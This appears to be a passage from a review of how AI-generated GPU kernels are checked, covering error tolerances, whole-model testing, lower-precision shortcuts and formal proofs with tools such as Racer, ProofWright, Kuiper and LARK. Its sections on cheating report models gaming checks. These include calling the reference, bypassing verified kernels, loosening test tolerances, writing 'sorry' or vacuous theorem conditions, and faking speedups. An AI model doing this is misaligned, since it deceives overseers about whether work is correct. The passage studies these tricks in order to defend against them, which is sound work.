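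A high-precision oracle resolves such cases. The harness computes the answer in 64 bits, measures the errors of both the reference and the candidate, and accepts the candidate if its error is, say, no more than twice the reference's. Liger's kernel would pass easily. But if the reference is inaccurate, this rule could accept an inaccurate candidate too. On two whole-network KernelBench tasks, *Measuring the Checker* found that the official reference differs from its 64-bit version by more than the benchmark's tolerance.

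Shi's tool, numoracle, avoids this by calculating a separate error limit for every number in the output. A developer writes the reference and marks where a correct kernel should round and to which format. The tool then tracks both the 64-bit value and the possible error through each step. On 13 Triton operations it raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs, and caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. Shi also tried 400 tuned tolerances on a subset of 53 faults. Those that kept false alarms to 1% for every kind of input caught at most 31, while numoracle caught 50. However, someone has to write the annotated reference for each task, which is a lot of work for a benchmark of 250 tasks. Shah and Shrestha's tolerance-free gates don't require this work, but they don't address ordinary rounding error.

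### What accepted errors do to a model

METR pointed out in 2025 that, in actual use, engineers also judge a kernel by how well the whole model performs with it. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 30 November 2026) tested 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard this way, putting them into 13 real models in three number formats. At least one of the model's outputs changed in 55.28% of 2,739 replacements.

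That percentage alone is weak evidence of faults, because a correct kernel that adds in a different order can also change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and one changed output is enough to count. In geometricagi's *kernel swapping performance* (2026), replacing the standard RMSNorm in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with Liger's version changed the model's word probabilities and its score on part of an exam. Shi used Liger's handwritten kernels as examples of correct code.

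Most changes in accuracy were small, but accuracy fell by more than 50% in 11 of the replacements. The worst case was Gemma-4-E4B, a language model from Google, whose score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU dropped from 67.0% to 5.5%. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing readable answers. This looks more like a kernel that breaks on inputs missing from the benchmark than a buildup of rounding errors.

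In 6,928 further evaluations, Wang and colleagues added errors of controlled size to see how much the models could tolerate. The effect depended on the number format, the operation and the exam. In Gemma-4-12B running in FP16, errors added to a normalization step after attention changed the output for 73.6% of MMLU questions. Errors of the same size in the final layer, which scores the possible next words, changed none. This is probably because an error in the normalization passes through all the later layers, while one in the final layer changes the output only if the top two words are nearly tied.

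Even a tolerance tailored to each operation can't guarantee that the model will behave the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that a kernel can pass kernel-level tests and still greatly change a model's behavior, and they urge benchmark designers to explore other criteria for correctness. Testing the whole model is the obvious candidate, and it would have caught the Gemma collapse at once. But it is slow, and a kernel that doesn't lower the model's score on one test may lower it on another. It works better as a last check before someone uses a kernel than as the test in a search that tries hundreds of kernels.

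### Lower precision as cheating or optimization

The tolerance also affects which kernel ranks first, because 16-bit arithmetic is much faster than 32-bit on recent GPUs. A kernel that does a 32-bit task in 16-bit arithmetic may rank first at a tolerance of 0.01 but may count as wrong at 0.0001.

KernelBench's creators considered lower precision fair. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) states that although the references use 32-bit numbers, lower-precision solutions are valid given the tolerance of 0.01. On this view, the tolerance is the specification, and using the error it allows is normal engineering. Many neural networks already run in 16 bits.

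Lin and colleagues instead list lower precision as the most common exploit in their data, but since some tasks don't need all 32 bits, they permit it if the input and output formats match the task and the result meets a tight tolerance. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes an agent's work on SOL-ExecBench in November, adopted a stricter rule during the run. Lower precision counts only if the kernel keeps the declared formats and passes a robustness check that the benchmark doesn't require, with a later recheck on 16 random seeds.

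The same team accepts kernels that use fast low-precision units to emulate 32-bit arithmetic. One method, 3xTF32, splits each number into a large part and a small remainder. In decimal, 3.14159 × 2.71828 becomes (3.14 + 0.00159) × (2.71 + 0.00828). Multiplying only the large parts gives 8.5094, which is off by 0.03. Adding the two cross products, 3.14 × 0.00828 and 0.00159 × 2.71, gives 8.53971, which is off by about 0.00001. The kernel recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy with three fast multiplications, so there seems to be little reason to reject it.

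Whether a kernel that uses plain 16-bit arithmetic passes a tight tolerance can depend on the test inputs. Suppose a kernel rounds its inputs to BF16, multiplies them, and adds up 131,072 products in 32 bits. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, each sum is about 32,768, and the rounding errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.25. The 32-bit tolerance of 0.0001, which scales with the size of the sum, allows an error of 3.3, so the kernel passes. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero, a typical sum is only about 360 and the error is about 0.85. The tolerance then allows only 0.04, so the same kernel fails.

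It would be better to specify which arithmetic each task allows, as the annotated references in numoracle do. Ouyang and colleagues are right that a kernel which follows the published rules isn't cheating. But when the reference runs in 32 bits, part of the speedup comes from the number format, and a user could have gotten that part in PyTorch by changing a setting or converting the inputs. If a task allows 16-bit arithmetic, the harness should time the reference in 16 bits as well.

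## Proving that a kernel matches its reference

Every check described so far runs a kernel on particular inputs. Some researchers instead want a mathematical proof, checked by a program, that the kernel and the reference compute the same function. A proof covers every input in its stated range, including values that random sampling would almost never produce.

*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) argues that testing can't be enough if the kernel's author may be trying to get past it. A softmax kernel could work normally on most inputs but run different code when the input contains one hidden value. No realistic number of random tests would find that value.

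A kernel that does no work cannot be proved equivalent to a reference that does, unless the reference returns the same answer for every input. Some KernelBench tasks always return zero, for example, so a kernel that just writes zeros could be proved equivalent to their references.

### A tiled sum, checked with symbols

The simplest way to cover all inputs at once is to run the kernel and the reference on letters instead of numbers. Suppose the reference adds four numbers in order, ((a + b) + c) + d, while the kernel splits them into two tiles and adds the subtotals, (a + b) + (c + d). Each program produces a formula, and a computer algebra program subtracts one from the other. If the difference simplifies to 0, the two programs agree for all values of a, b, c and d.

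Memory that nobody has initialized gets a letter too. In the table, u stands for whatever the output buffer held before the kernel ran:

| Kernel | Its formula | Difference from the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two tiles | (a + b) + (c + d) | 0 | equivalent |
| Reads c twice | (a + b) + (c + c) | c − d | wrong, for example at c = 1, d = 0 |
| Forgets to set its total to zero | u + (a + b) + (c + d) | u | wrong unless u happens to be 0 |
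| Writes nothing | u | u − a − b − c − d | wrong unless u happens to be the answer |

The last row shows the memory reuse exploit of February 2025. If a test runs the reference first, u can equal the answer, but a proof has to hold for every u.

Writing out all the terms is impractical for a long sum, so a proof can use induction. If the running total equals the sum of the first j tiles before a pass through the loop, it equals the sum of the first j + 1 tiles afterwards. The total starts at zero, so after the last tile it is the full sum.

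All of this holds for real numbers, which have unlimited digits. In 32-bit floating point, let a = 16,777,216, b = c = 1 and d = −16,777,216. The exact sum is 2. The format can't represent 16,777,217, so the reference loses both ones to rounding and returns 0, while the tiled kernel loses only one and returns 1. The equivalence proof is still valid, but it doesn't show which result is more accurate or whether either error is acceptable.

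### Racer

Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, apply this method to whole kernels. A user supplies the kernel, a second kernel as the reference, the tensor shapes, and the number and grouping of the threads. Racer then works through four steps:

1. It compiles both kernels to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents publicly.
2. It runs every thread on symbols, makes threads wait for each other where the code requires it, and reports reads and writes that conflict.
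3. It subtracts the two formulas for each number in the output and tries to simplify the difference to 0.
4. If that fails, it tries specific numbers in exact arithmetic, and then uses a solver, Z3, to search for an input on which the formulas differ.

Racer returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" with an example input, or "unknown". Many of a kernel's outputs use the same formula on different inputs, so Racer proves one and reuses the proof for the others. For one kernel with 8,192 outputs, this reduced the work to 16 proofs and the check took 71 seconds. Without reuse, it exceeded its 600-second limit.

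Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. It proved 1,698 of them (70.5%) equivalent in at least one configuration and found no problems in any other. It rejected 499 (20.7%), mostly for using unsupported operations or patterns, flagged 197 as possible bugs, and timed out on 14.

Each proof behind the 70.5% figure covers only one set of shapes and one arrangement of threads. The reference was sometimes a simple kernel drafted by a language model, and sometimes the same kernel in another configuration. In the second case, "equivalent" means only that the two configurations agree, so a mistake common to both would go unnoticed.

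The bugs that Vu and Tan found with Racer are stronger evidence. They found 82 in 23 libraries, 76 of which were new, and developers have already fixed 29. One normalization kernel adds a tiny constant where it should subtract it. The resulting error is smaller than the tolerance, so an ordinary test can't distinguish it from rounding. Another kernel should set every number at or below a threshold of 0.5 to zero, but it leaves 0.5 itself unchanged.

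The researchers estimate that even testing every possible input would find only 47 of the 82 bugs. The others depend on factors such as leftover memory and thread timing. NVIDIA's memory checker found 18. Volta, an earlier checker introduced in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), found 9, partly because it doesn't support many of the instructions these kernels use. The comparison favors Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

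### ProofWright

Racer compares two kernels, but a KernelBench reference is a PyTorch program. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, November 2025) starts from the PyTorch code and divides the problem into two proofs, one that the kernel is safe and one that it computes the right function.

The safety proof uses VerCors, a program verifier based on permissions. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write to the location and any fraction of it to read. If the threads' permissions for a location never add up to more than 1, no thread can write to it while another is using it. To check this, VerCors needs annotations in the code that state each thread's permissions. In ProofWright, a language model writes these annotations and revises them when VerCors reports an error.

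On 100 level 1 kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4, this established memory safety and freedom from races for 74. In another 17 cases the annotations seemed reasonable but VerCors failed to confirm them, and in the last 9 the model couldn't find the right permissions. The model depended heavily on a guide it compiled from worked examples and its own earlier successes. It verified no kernels with only reference material on VerCors, and 13 when ten worked examples were added.

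The 74% refers to safety, and a safe kernel may still fail to do its task. For example, a kernel that writes nothing can't write to the wrong place, but it also produces no output.

Equivalence takes three more steps:

1. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, translates the PyTorch code into a definition in Rocq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof).
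2. A language model writes a Rocq formula for what the CUDA kernel computes, and proves that it equals the definition.
3. The model turns the formula into an annotation on the kernel, and VerCors checks that the kernel satisfies it.

This worked for 14 of the 100 kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output. For three loss functions, it covered the elementwise part but not the sum that follows.

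The third step is the weak one because no program checks that the annotation still means what the Rocq formula meant. Chatterjee and colleagues compared them by hand, and their own example shows how this can go wrong. The paper correctly proves in Rocq that relu can be written as (x + |x|) / 2, but the annotation printed a page later has x + |x| / 2, and so does the kernel below it. For x = 2, this gives 3 instead of 2, and for x = −2 it gives −1 instead of 0. It may only be a mistake made in preparing the paper, but the kernel matches its annotation, so this error would not cause VerCors to reject it. The paper's claim that "we will never verify a program that is incorrect" is true only if the annotation is right.

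### Kernels verified as they are written

ProofWright has to deal with whatever CUDA code it receives. With Kuiper, the kernel's author writes the code, a specification and a proof together in a special language, built on the proof-oriented language F★, and Kuiper generates the CUDA code afterwards. Martínez and Sorensen had Claude models do this for level 1 of KernelBench, in two phases:

1. The model writes the kernel. Kuiper's type checker rules out memory errors and races, and the generated CUDA code has to pass KernelBench's ordinary tests.
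2. The model writes a specification, such as "the output is the matrix product of the inputs", and adds the facts needed to prove it, such as what is true on each pass through a loop. The verifier's error messages go back to the model until the proof succeeds.

All 100 tasks ended up with verified kernels, partly because the models could choose kernels that were easy to prove correct and build them from parts already in Kuiper's library. The three loss functions after the first took only about 60 lines each. A person also planned the work, helped when the models got stuck, and reviewed every result.

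How much the proofs guarantee varies. The paper's text counts 14 kernels whose specification fixes the output exactly in floating point, though the table in its appendix marks 22. For the rest, the specification requires only that the output approximates the answer over the real numbers, with no limit on the error. In one task with sums of about a million products, a plain kernel differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5 and failed KernelBench's test. A version that keeps track of the digits lost in rounding differed by about 0.03. Both satisfy the same specification. (The paper describes the outputs as being of order one, but a million products of random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about 262,000, so the larger error is only about 0.02%.)

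The models also cheated to get around the proofs. Early on, they submitted Python code that called the PyTorch reference, wrote CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and made their own test scripts with adjusted tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned each of these in writing and had a person check the results. F★'s admit command also makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. A text scan now checks every kernel for this command, although a few technical proofs about GPU resources are still missing.

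### LARK

LARK, from November 2026, combines the advantages of the two approaches: it accepts ordinary low-level code but has a proof assistant check nearly everything about it. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, use Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. The input is a PyTorch task, a kernel in PTX, CUDA or AMD's HIP, and a description of the memory buffers and the launch. LARK then proceeds as follows:

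1. A fixed translator turns the kernel into data that Lean can reason about. Another program prints the data back as code, which has to match the original byte for byte.
2. Lean checks a proof that no two threads can interfere with each other. The translator usually generates this proof, and a language model tries if it can't.
3. A language model reorganizes the long list of instructions into loops and blocks, and proves that the new version does the same as the old one.
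4. A language model proves that the reorganized version computes the result of the PyTorch task, using induction for the loops as in the tiled sum.

LARK's finished theorem states that for every input, whatever else is in memory, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the right answer in the output buffer. A kernel that relies on an answer left over in memory can't satisfy it. But LARK models memory as unbounded, so the theorem doesn't rule out writes past the end of a buffer, an error that ProofWright and Racer do check for.

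Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark of low-level kernels. On its 12 single-operation tasks, the language model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP and 9 in CUDA. Two weaker models completed only the 3 elementwise tasks in each language. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 5 tasks that combine several operations, including a version of FlashAttention.

LARK also verified 9 of 10 kernels from popular libraries, but most had been modified from their published versions in ways that affected what they compute. One lost the step that unpacks its 4-bit weights. LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because one thread could read a number while another was writing it. The kernel never uses that number, so the race is harmless in practice, but LARK rejects every race to be safe.

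The proofs are expensive. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 in model fees per proved kernel, whereas Sakana's system cost about $15 per kernel for writing and optimization.

### Proofs that cheat

A language model rewarded for finishing proofs can cheat as easily as one rewarded for fast kernels. It can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. It could also add the desired result as an axiom, or prove an easier theorem than the one intended. A subtler trick is to give the theorem a condition that nothing can meet. For example, any claim is true of every number that is both above 5 and below 3, because no such number exists.

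LARK has a defense against each:

- It rejects any proof that contains "sorry", and has Lean list the axioms behind each theorem. Only Lean's standard ones are allowed.
- No model writes the theorem. Fixed definitions generate it from the task's list of inputs and outputs, before anyone has seen the kernel.
- A separate proof, done once for all tasks, establishes that the theorem's conditions can be met.
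- Nobody has to trust the model's reorganized version of the kernel, because Lean checks that it is equivalent to the original.

Each result can also be exported as a Lean project, so that others can check it without LARK.

To test LARK, Zhang and colleagues made 42 altered kernels, each by introducing one harmful change into a verified kernel, such as removing a barrier or replacing a plus with a minus. LARK rejected all 42. This is reassuring but expected, since LARK rejects any kernel it can't prove correct. It would accept a wrong kernel only if one of its assumptions were false.

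The main part that no proof covers is the Lean version of the PyTorch task, which a language model helps write. The researchers test it against PyTorch on random inputs. The method therefore still relies on sampling, but only once per task and before there is a kernel that could exploit the sampling.

### What the proofs leave open

Rounding is the largest gap in a proof over the real numbers. Such a proof can't distinguish a kernel that does a 32-bit task in 16-bit arithmetic from one that uses all 32 bits, so it can't detect the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench. A relu that turns NaN into 0 would also pass, because LARK covers only ordinary numbers. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding and NaN handling to a separate numerical test.

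Another approach is to write proofs about floating-point numbers directly. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (October 2026) does this in Lean for a broad set of basic neural network kernels, under explicit assumptions. It also identifies faults in AI-written kernels that had passed ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers. But the tiled sum and the plain sum differ in floating point, so a useful theorem about them would need to bound the error instead of proving exact equality.

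The proofs also describe a model of the GPU, which could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared every operation in their model with a real GPU on random inputs, and found that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when it computes 2ˣ. Their argument that threads can safely be treated as running one after another relies on a known theorem that they haven't proved in Lean. NVIDIA's software still has to translate PTX into machine code, and none of these proofs covers that step. Martínez and Sorensen reply that the trusted parts are the same for every kernel, so people can examine them once and keep improving them. This is an advantage over reviewing thousands of kernels one by one.

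The tools cover the most heavily optimized kernels least well. LARK rejects kernels that use BF16 or 8-bit numbers, atomic additions, or the asynchronous instructions behind the fastest matrix multiplications on recent NVIDIA GPUs. VerCors doesn't support tensor cores. Racer handles atomic additions and some asynchronous copies, but only for fixed shapes. LARK's theorems also hold only for fixed sizes, which is enough under KernelBench's rules but not for a library that has to accept any size.

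Finally, a correct kernel can be slow. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that most of their kernels can't compete with hand-tuned code. LARK's verified PTX kernels were on average 2.6 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler, but that figure comes from an ordinary timer, with the usual weaknesses. The proof covers only the kernel, not the Python code that launches it. A candidate could still get a false speedup by running a proved kernel in a side stream, or by including the kernel and never calling it, so the harness has to confirm that it timed the proved kernel.
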